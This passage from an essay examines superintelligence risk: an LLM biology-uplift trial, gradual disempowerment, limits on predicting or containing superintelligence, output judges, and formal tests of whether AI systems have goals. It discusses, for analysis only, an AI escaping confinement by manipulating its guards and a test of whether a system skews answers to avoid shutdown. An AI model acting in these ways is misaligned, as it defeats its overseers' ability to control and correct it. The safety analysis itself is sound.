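Researchers can test whether AI helps beginners do dangerous kinds of laboratory work, which is a smaller part of the argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

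The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

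With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made success slightly less likely.

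This is evidence against a large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence about better ones. The participants failed partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes a superintelligence would presumably make far less often. The participants may also have lacked skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The trial can't show how much each problem contributed, so it can't show how much difficulty would remain with perfect advice. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't include trained biologists, who may be better at spotting bad advice and using good advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

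### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions can also do harm that nobody intends. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. Companies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things and pay taxes. If AI systems do most of the work, these institutions can carry on without people.

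*Position*, a 2025 conference version of the argument, gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. Suppose a strike halves everyone's wages for a year. A state that gets 90% of its revenue from taxing wages loses 45% of that revenue, but one that gets 5% from wages loses only 2.5% and can wait for the strikers to give up. The AI-funded state could also use AI to influence what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

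Culture could change in a similar way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that societies have so far needed customs that keep people alive and productive. A society that depended on AI could drift towards customs that do neither. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other and could become permanent. They think people could even go extinct, because they need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and might lose the means to claim it. They argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

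None of this requires an AI system with goals. A company replaces its staff because a system does the work better or more cheaply. Leaving the final decision to people, as Karnofsky's tool AI does, may not help much. A minister who approves every recommendation because the system is nearly always right still holds office, but has little influence over what the government does.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI systems could be good if the systems were well aligned and more competent than people. Defenders of the view that the danger comes from users and institutions ask whose wishes such systems would follow. If they served the state in general, officials would only rubber-stamp their decisions, and if they served a president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship.

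Other critics point out that shareholders already know very little about how their companies work, yet usually receive the profits. People who owned shares in AI-run companies might therefore stay rich without doing anything. Defenders compare these shareholders to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows that ownership doesn't guarantee a lasting share of future growth. But the aristocrats didn't starve, and people who own no shares would be much worse off.

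Critics also expect people to notice the problem and act. An honest predictor would help, since anyone could ask it how likely elections are to stop affecting policy within 20 years. But even after a warning, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs, so people would probably need laws to act on it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would fight back much sooner than the scenario assumes. He objects that the scenario's feedback loops only ever make things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People have often organised against new technologies or changed how they used them. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". His objection is strong against treating gradual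 disempowerment as the natural course of events, but weaker against the claim that the process becomes irreversible, because strikes and boycotts work best while the economy still needs workers and customers. The conflict he expects could also be dangerous.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates this kind of disaster as about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by a small group seizing power. The notes are very rough by their own description, so the figure is best read as one critic's ranking of the dangers. But the ranking fits the strongest objections, which suggest that if most people lost power, somebody else would usually gain it.

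### Whether this is a risk of superintelligence

Some critics regard all of this as the ordinary risk of a powerful technology in the wrong hands. Nielsen largely agrees, and accepts that his real concern is human ingenuity used for destruction. He thinks superintelligence matters because it could quickly uncover dangers that people might otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. Defenders of the misuse argument see a larger difference from earlier technologies. They say one AI system could help with hacking, propaganda and weapons design, while a nuclear weapon can only destroy, and that anyone who has the system can copy it for almost nothing.

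Building a superintelligence without goals would remove most of the danger if the danger comes mainly from bad goals, but not if it comes mainly from the power the system gives its users. In that case the danger would remain, and might increase because the system would be easier to sell. Nielsen believes something like this has already happened, because training models on human approval made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start the race to build more powerful systems. In a June 2025 postscript, he says he fears that many alignment researchers at the leading companies have made extinction more likely, and hopes he is wrong. A successful Scientist AI could raise the same problem, since a more honest and accurate predictor would also be more useful.

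Other researchers put alignment first. They argue that the defences Nielsen favours, such as stronger institutions and work on protective technologies, only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. Nielsen replies that rival groups would build their own systems with different aims, unless one organisation gained total control or governments became far better at managing such power. Permanent protection is even harder to argue for if the superintelligence has no goals, because it wouldn't protect anyone on its own initiative. Someone would have to ask it the right questions and act on the answers, and an attacker could do the same. Safety would depend heavily on controls outside the system, such as limits on who can use it, screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, and laws that keep governments answerable to citizens whose labour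 they no longer need.

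## The case that nothing concrete can be known about it

All the views so far make predictions about a system that nobody has built and that would be far more intelligent than the people making them. Sceptics think none of these predictions deserves much confidence. They argue that people wouldn't know what outputs a superintelligence without goals would produce, because its reasoning would be beyond them, or what outcomes would follow, because it would have no aim from which to infer them. They also argue that people wouldn't even know which kinds of outcome were possible, just as nobody in 1850 could have listed nuclear war among the ways the next century might go wrong. If the sceptics are right, a claim that such a system is safe has no better basis than a claim that it is dangerous.

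### Vinge's wall

The best-known version of this view comes from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed the problem first, when they extrapolated from existing technology and ran into an "opaque wall across the future". He had experienced this himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his memory of submitting a story of this kind to the editor John Campbell, who replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

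Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast, which people can imagine by picturing themselves with more time. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he compared to the difference between a person and a dog. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time might never reach a single human insight. If a superintelligence differs from people as people differ from dogs, thinking harder about it won't help people understand it much.

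But Vinge went on to make several forecasts about life beyond the wall. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expected attempts to confine them to fail. A mind that thought a million times faster than its guards would have nearly two years to plan for each minute of theirs, and could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Vinge's forecasts often assume that the machine has goals. This one assumes that it wants to get out. His remark that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits also assumes goals, since people have purposes of their own that rabbits don't share.

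### Predicting the winner

The usual answer to Vinge is that people can foresee what a superior mind will achieve even if they can't foresee how. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagined watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only look for the best one, and would guess the same move whichever man was playing. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help the weak player predict individual moves, but it does let them predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

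Predicting the moves can be far harder than predicting the outcome. Suppose that at each of Kasparov's 40 turns an observer finds three moves equally likely. The chance of guessing all 40 correctly is about 1 in 10¹⁹, yet the observer may be 95% sure of the result. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict the destination, even without knowing where the journey starts. To do this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and is able to get him there.

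Yudkowsky says the game's outcome is predictable because he knows Kasparov's goals. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* contrasts this with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. An observer would be as unsure of each move as with a champion, but would have no reason to expect the moves to turn out well, and so would be unsure of the result too. Someone facing a superintelligence without goals is closer to this position, because knowing that a system is brilliant doesn't help predict the outcome if the system isn't steering toward one.

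A system trained to be accurate isn't a random player, though, so part of Yudkowsky's answer still applies to it. People who can't guess its forecasts can still expect about nine in ten of the events it rates at 90% to happen. But they can't predict from its accuracy alone what the world will be like. If the system advises a government on a war, its accuracy doesn't determine who wins. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 0.02 and 0.99 were both accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't even determine whether the bank survives.

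An outcome can also be predictable without a goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity has no aim and nobody can calculate the ball's path around the bumpers. Another commenter replied that anyone who knows the chance of each bounce knows everything relevant about the machine, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. In a simplified machine, a ball falls through 100 rows of pins and bounces left or right with equal chance at each. It can take about 10³⁰ different paths, yet more than 99% of balls bounce to the right between 35 and 65 times. An observer can therefore foresee where an aimless process will end by understanding its mechanism. The sceptic has to show that people couldn't understand a superintelligence's mechanism well enough to make such predictions.

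### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" for predicting what a system will do, and a thermostat illustrates all of them. An engineer taking the *physical stance* works out what the thermostat will do from the state of its parts and the laws of physics. An owner taking the *design stance* ignores the parts and assumes that the thermostat works as its makers intended, so it will switch on the heating when the room gets cold. An owner taking the *intentional stance* treats the thermostat as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer, and predicts that it will do whatever serves that desire. The intentional stance is unnecessary for a thermostat, but it is almost the only practical way to predict a chess champion.

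On Dennett's account, having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of being reliably predictable when others take the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to the system. This doesn't require a humanlike inner life. A system without goals is therefore one whose behavior can't be reliably predicted from desires, whatever is happening inside it. Predictions from beliefs may still work. If an honest system represents the world accurately, people can predict its answer to any question they can already answer, such as the boiling point of water, but not its answers to the questions that would make a superintelligence worth building.

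The physical and design stances can still be applied in principle to a system without goals, but the way developers build neural networks makes both difficult to use. If a network has a trillion weights and uses each of them once for every word it produces, a clerk doing one multiplication per second would need about 32,000 years to work out a single word. A computer can do the same calculation in an instant, but that amounts to running the network. Developers can safely run an isolated copy and read the output before anybody acts on it. This shows them how the system answers one question, but not why it gives that answer or how it would answer the next question.

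The design stance works for a thermostat because somebody chose each part for a purpose. The developers of a neural network choose the data, the training objective and the architecture, but an algorithm finds the weights. The developers can predict that, in conditions like those of training, the network will do roughly what training rewarded. In the earlier maze example, people who expected the agent to reach doors would have been right until a blue door appeared. LawZero's design can be seen as an attempt to make the design stance work again, since it gives the network a mathematical target, the posterior, that doesn't depend on anybody's reading of the weights. But nobody can calculate the posterior, and the trained network might deviate from it.

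The sceptic is therefore right that people lose their easiest method of prediction, the intentional stance, and have only weak versions of the physical and design stances. Those two are weak because networks are so large and hard to read. Nothing in Dennett's scheme makes that ignorance permanent, and better methods of studying and testing networks could partly remedy it.

### Yampolskiy's proof

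Showing that there is a permanent limit on what can be known would require a proof, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short one. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

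Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if people know those objectives. Although the definition mentions objectives, the proof assumes only that the system is smarter than people. If the proof holds, it also applies to a system that only answers questions.

This argument proves less than it seems to, however. It rules out only a person who can predict every one of a system's answers. Somebody who correctly predicted 990 out of 1,000, because people already knew those 990, wouldn't be as smart as the system. The argument also has to exclude help from machines, because the clerk with the weights, given 32,000 years for each word, would predict every answer without understanding any of them. And a system can be hard to predict without being smarter than people. Arbital's *Cognitive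 uncontainability* notes that it may just search among possibilities that people find hard to think about, which fits the evolved oscillator that picked up signals from nearby computers.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict some things statistically. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a larger scale even though nobody can find their details without running every step. This suggests that someone who doesn't know a system's outputs may still know something about the outcomes, even if the system has no goals.

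Yampolskiy again assumes that the system has goals when he explains why safety work is still worthwhile. He says people can predict something about the systems they design, because all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. Bostrom's reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, makes the same assumption. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several of them, he expected economic theory to predict some of their behaviour, and he suggested that people could learn a good deal about the future by working out which values the first one would have. None of this applies to a system without values or goals. Nielsen's reply, which Yampolskiy also quotes, applies better to such a system. He proposed excluding futures that the laws of physics don't allow, and those laws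 hold whether or not a system has goals.

### Harm and the halting problem

A different proof concerns harm itself. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

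Now suppose that somebody had a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always said correctly whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches its second step, and so harms people, exactly when *T* stops on *I*. Running Harm on the new program would therefore show whether *T* stops on *I*. No procedure can determine this for every *T* and *I*, so no such Harm procedure can exist.

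The proof is correct and doesn't depend on the system having goals. But it rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. The theorem leaves open whether developers could prove something useful about the one system they intend to switch on.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs for an idealised computer that do as much as possible before stopping. They noted in 2016 that there were about 40 programs with five internal states that nobody had been able to prove run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled these cases. It determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs stops, and the whole proof was checked by computer.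 The longest-running program that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. A problem that nobody can solve in general may therefore have a complete solution for a large class of cases. A sceptic can fairly answer that these programs are tiny and that the previous such result was over 40 years old.

Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify some restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't be so limited. They say it would take the state of the world as input and be able to simulate any other program. This argument is stronger than the theorem alone, because if one fixed system can run any program it receives, undecidable cases can enter through its input, and no procedure will predict its behaviour on every input.

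Some guarantees are still possible. A system that runs any program a user types, but has no instruction for deleting files, will never delete a file, and developers can know this without predicting what each program will do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could build in such guarantees. A network that makes a single pass from input to output always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations. Testers could then, in principle, check every input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits (roughly 125 typed characters), which is far too many to test. A method that takes less computation is to pass each output through a judge, a separate program that approves or rejects it, and to replace any rejected output with one the judge accepts. Only approved outputs then leave the system.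 LawZero's guardrail works similarly.

The guarantee can disappear when the network runs in a loop, as agents require, until it signals that it has finished. It may never send that signal, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time may miss the combined effect of a long series. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a hard limit on the number of steps. In this respect, a system that answers one question and stops is easier to reason about than an agent.

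In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) thinks such restrictions offer little. He accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system at a single moment, though the check may take impossibly long. But he proves that no general procedure can tell whether a safety property will still hold after a system next rewrites itself. He also doesn't think a second AI could supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would need auditing too.

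His conclusion that only narrow AI can have lasting guarantees depends partly on what he means by general. He counts a system as general only if it keeps modifying itself in open-ended ways, so a network whose weights stay fixed during use would count as narrow even if it outdid the best experts at nearly everything. Its developers would have to check it again after each update, which would be a serious burden but not impossible.

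The general result is in some dispute. Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, develops a separate theory of machine traits and finds that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent or contained.

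For a system that only answers questions, the greater difficulty is determining which answers are harmful, and this lies outside computability theory. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues treats harm as an instruction that a program either executes or doesn't. But an answer about a new microbe can do harm only if someone uses it, and whether it does then depends on biology and on the user. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical problem is defining the judge that approves outputs. A proof that the judge approves every output shows that the outputs are harmless only if the judge identifies harm correctly.

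### Powers instead of minds

In his online book *Better without AI*, David Chapman accepts that the extreme scenarios are possible, but thinks people can't reason about them usefully because almost nothing constrains what an imaginary superintelligence could do. So he would rather people worry about specific powers that an AI system might have or give to others. If a system can help somebody break into a power grid, people need to protect the grid, whatever kind of mind the system has, if any.

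This is sensible advice for a superintelligence without goals because it avoids the hardest question, which is what the system wants. Researchers can measure a power in either an agent or a question-answering system, and they did so in the persuasion experiments and the laboratory trial without first settling what the models wanted. Chapman also thinks milder disasters are more likely than extinction. He describes governments taking actions that make no sense to their own leaders and companies following strategies that nobody in them understands, both of which a system without goals could cause.

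The approach works less well for powers that nobody has thought of. It also gives little help with priorities. To divide spending between protecting the grid and preventing an unlikely disaster that would kill everyone, people need some judgement about the extreme scenarios that Chapman sets aside.

Other critics question the concept of intelligence itself. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Persuasion, argues that intelligence is a judgement, more like "beauty" or "virtue" than an objective quantity on which machines and people can be compared. It adds that psychologists recognise many forms of intelligence. If so, "far more intelligent than people" has no definite meaning, and nothing definite can follow from it.

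The objection is sound against arguments that treat intelligence as a single scale and infer that a system high enough on it would have unlimited power. It has less force against a definition based on tasks, because people can check whether a system beats the best experts at proving theorems, forecasting elections or designing proteins without agreeing on what intelligence is. But two systems could both exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks and still differ greatly in the few that matter most for a given danger. For example, one might be brilliant at chemistry and poor at understanding people, and the other might have the opposite strengths. Predictions therefore have to start from stated abilities, because the word "superintelligence" alone supports very few.

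### Outcomes nobody has thought of

We can measure a system's known abilities and still not know what kinds of outcome are possible. This ignorance differs from ordinary uncertainty. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged the size of an explosion they expected, but a scientist in 1850 couldn't have estimated the danger of nuclear weapons, because the idea didn't exist. A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but can't tell from a list of known dangers how much of that probability belongs to harmful outcomes.

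A sceptic who claims that nothing concrete can be known about superintelligence can't give a direct example from it, since any example would be something a person had thought of. That makes the claim hard to refute or support. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Davidmanheim doubts whether achievements beyond all human understanding are a coherent idea. He argues that a city its inhabitants couldn't make sense of would be a bad city. Music that sounded like static to everyone might have a brilliant structure, but people couldn't tell it from noise, and he isn't sure it would contain any genius. If such achievements aren't possible, he thinks people are more likely to lose power to AI gradually than to die suddenly by means they can't understand.

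His examples are things made for people to live in or enjoy, so they have to suit people to succeed. A poison doesn't have to, and people can die of something they have no concept of, as they did of bacterial infections for most of history. The doubt is therefore more persuasive about art and cities than about weapons, and it doesn't rule out a harmful answer that works for reasons nobody can follow.

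## Whether one can tell that a system has no goals

The arguments so far assume that a system either has goals or doesn't, and most of them assume that somebody could find out which. Neither assumption is obviously true. People can describe even a falling stone as trying to reach the ground, and a neural network has no labelled part that would show whether it has goals. Researchers have proposed at least three formal tests, but these give different results even for a thermostat.

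### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. An observer watches the system and works out how probable its behaviour would be under each hypothesis. If the observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, then

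P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Here *M*_g is the average probability that the agents under consideration would behave this way, weighted by how plausible each seemed at the start. *M*_d is the same average for devices.

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a charger at the left end, and moves left ten times in a row. An agent that wants the charger and errs 5% of the time would do this with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60. A robot that moved at random would do it with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. If these were the only two hypotheses, and equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent would be 99.8%.

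But a robot built to turn left, with the same error rate, would also produce this record with probability 0.60. If the only choices are an agent and a left-turning robot, the ten trials leave the probability of an agent at 50%, and a thousand more like them would too. To tell the two apart, the observer has to move the charger to the right end. The agent then goes right with probability 0.95 and the left-turning robot with probability 0.05, so going right once raises the probability of an agent from 50% to 95%.

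The answer also depends on which other explanations the observer considers. In the original layout, suppose the observer allows two goals (reaching the left end or the right end) and three devices (always left, always right, random), with equal weights within each group. Then *M*_g is about 0.30, *M*_d is about 0.20, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 60%. If the observer adds three devices that would almost never go left ten times running, *M*_d falls to about 0.10 and the probability rises to 75%, even though the robot's behaviour is the same.

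Orseau and colleagues accept this. They hold that every physical system can be described either way, and that the probability measures how much sense each description makes to a particular observer. A further problem is that their broadest version, which considers every computable device and favours short programs, includes some programs that are agents written out as devices. The device hypothesis can therefore never fall behind the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, which weakens this effect.

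One test of the method used a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of square in front, while the agents each wanted one balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The method also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so it can classify a system as an agent even when the system pursues its goal inefficiently.

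A thermostat is a borderline case on this account, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, clearly counts as having a goal, even though it plays well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. This is because describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

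By that standard, LawZero's Predictor might count as an agent whose goal is accuracy. That would be no reason to fear it, because the dangerous goals are about the effects of a system's outputs. A test for goals in general doesn't distinguish those from other goals.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. They think the earlier method can go wrong because it considers only actual behaviour. By that method, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe might pass for an agent, because it is perfect for stopping the water. Their definition excludes the rock because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a goal can't give a shorter description of behaviour that is already very simple, which is the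 difficulty with the robot that always goes left.

In their example a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it aims 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Aiming right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and aiming left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter can now change either fact and give the mouse time to learn about it. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start aiming left. If the ice instead gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should aim *away* from the cheese. A mouse with a fixed habit of stepping towards wherever the cheese usually is would adapt to the first change but not to the second.

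An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold. The thermostat *together with its designers* passes, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same distinction to systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, because its weights no longer change. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, and that a search for goals should usually include that process. Modern language models complicate this, because they can react to a change described in the prompt without retraining.

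The definition suggests that one can test a system that only answers questions by changing what an answer will lead to and seeing whether the answer changes. But some honest answers should change. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of 0.99 was accurate only because depositors would read it and panic. If they stopped reading forecasts, an honest forecaster would have to change its forecast to 0.02, and the test would make it look like an agent.

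Testers could avoid this by asking about things that the answer can't affect, such as the melting point of an alloy. In some trials they would tell the system that a high figure will lead its operators to shut it down, and in others that a high figure will lead them to buy more computers. A system without goals should give the same figure every time. If the figure moved in the direction that kept the system running, that would be strong evidence of a goal. A steady figure would be weaker evidence, because the system might not believe the testers, or might have a goal that neither outcome would affect.

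### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They first choose a possible goal. They then consider a range of models of behaviour, from one that always makes the worst choice for that goal, through one that chooses at random, to one that always makes the best choice, and find the model that best predicts what the system does. The score is the amount by which this prediction beats chance. For a single choice between two options it is

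max over models of 𝔼[log *q*(choice)] − log(1/2),

where *q*(choice) is the probability the model gives to the choice the system actually makes.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is, the best-fitting model does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A model that chooses at random averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always avoids it, because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to happen by accident than getting it every time.

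The robot that always goes left shows how much the score depends on the surroundings. If the charger is always on the left, this robot scores 0.69, the same as a robot whose goal is to reach the charger. If the charger is equally often at either end, the robot that goes left reaches it half of the time and scores zero, without any change in its behavior, while a robot that always finds the charger still scores 0.69.

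The score also depends on which outcomes the testers measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. But any system that always responds to the same input in the same way can get the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so measuring a language model against its own text is of little use. If a system is steering something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. When the testers don't know the goal, they can have a program search a large family of possible goals, but the search may miss the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

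Goals that are easy to achieve leave the least evidence. MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and made the task easier by enlarging the target area. The system's goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell, even though it still behaved perfectly, because more of the other ways it could have behaved would also have succeeded. This makes it harder to test whether a forecaster has goals. A forecaster that wanted people to keep using it would mostly need to be accurate, so its record might look the same as that of a forecaster that wanted nothing.

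One of their theorems is more encouraging. If a system can influence next week only through things that testers can measure tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's outcomes as for next week's, so testers needn't wait decades to find evidence of a long-term goal. For a system that answers questions, though, the first outcome is the answer itself, which is the one outcome for which the score is uninformative. Testers would instead have to measure what people believe and do after reading the answer.

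### Whether capable systems must act as if they had goals

Coherence arguments try to show that every highly capable system must behave as if it had goals, which would reduce the need for tests. Suppose that Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade up. Somebody can lead her from a cherry to a banana to an apple and back to a cherry, and she will have lost three cents for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out such circles, chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. According to coherence arguments, a superintelligence wouldn't waste resources as Ann does, so it would act like a maximiser and therefore like something with goals.

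Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the last step fails. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. A robot that only twitches at random maximises the function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else it might have done, even though it isn't trying to do anything.

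The *Comment* accepts that the argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Some defenders of coherence arguments find that connection in training. If developers grade a system on later results, training will weed out versions that go round in circles and is unlikely to produce one that values its own twitches. That is a good argument about systems trained in this way, but it depends on the training. The theorem by itself gives no reason to expect goals in a predictor that nobody grades on results.

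Other critics question whether a capable system has to satisfy the axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a job in music against a job in medicine, and still be unable to rank them if the music job pays ten dollars more. If they had been exactly indifferent at first, the extra ten dollars would have made them prefer the music job.

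A trader could try to exploit such a person by getting them to trade the better-paid music job for the medical job, and then the medical job for the music job at the old salary. The person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down, which never requires them to act against a preference. A system could follow the same rule and avoid exploitation without being a maximiser. Supporters of the axiom reply that after many such choices the system would look from the outside as if it had ranked everything. Even if it would, having a fixed ranking is not the same as having a goal about the world, as the twitching robot shows.

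Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but in the title she claims only a force, not a proof. In 2022 she stressed that nobody knows how strong this force is, or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. Incoherent systems may also be bad at repairing themselves. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Now it prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences are still circular.

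Grace also describes how far a system could go in pursuing one simple goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees by switching the heating on and off. A better one might also open the windows. A system close to a true maximiser would upgrade the house, pay for research, and build a mining empire for the same purpose. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because computing the best action is intractable, and people aren't perfect maximisers either. Whether a superintelligence has goals may therefore be a poor question to ask. It matters more how far the system would go, and in which circumstances.

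### Testing real systems

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. Performance alone can't measure this, because a model can also fail for lack of skill. Suppose a model measures objects accurately when that is the whole task, but carelessly when it is one step in a longer job. It had the skill to do better, so it wasn't fully pursuing the goal. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most weren't fully goal-directed in this sense.

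This is a sensible way to measure how hard a model works on an assigned task, but it does not test for hidden goals. A model that put little effort into the user's goal would score low whether it had no goals of its own or different ones. The models tested also date from early 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

Any test of behaviour covers only the situations that somebody tried. Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to a system, drawn at random from the kind it will get in use, and find no sign of a hidden goal. They can then be 95% confident that it acts on such a goal in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. Over a million questions, that still allows nearly a thousand cases. The calculation also doesn't cover situations that can't come up in a test, such as the first time a system has the chance to influence a government. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical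 systems can get arbitrarily different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different surroundings.

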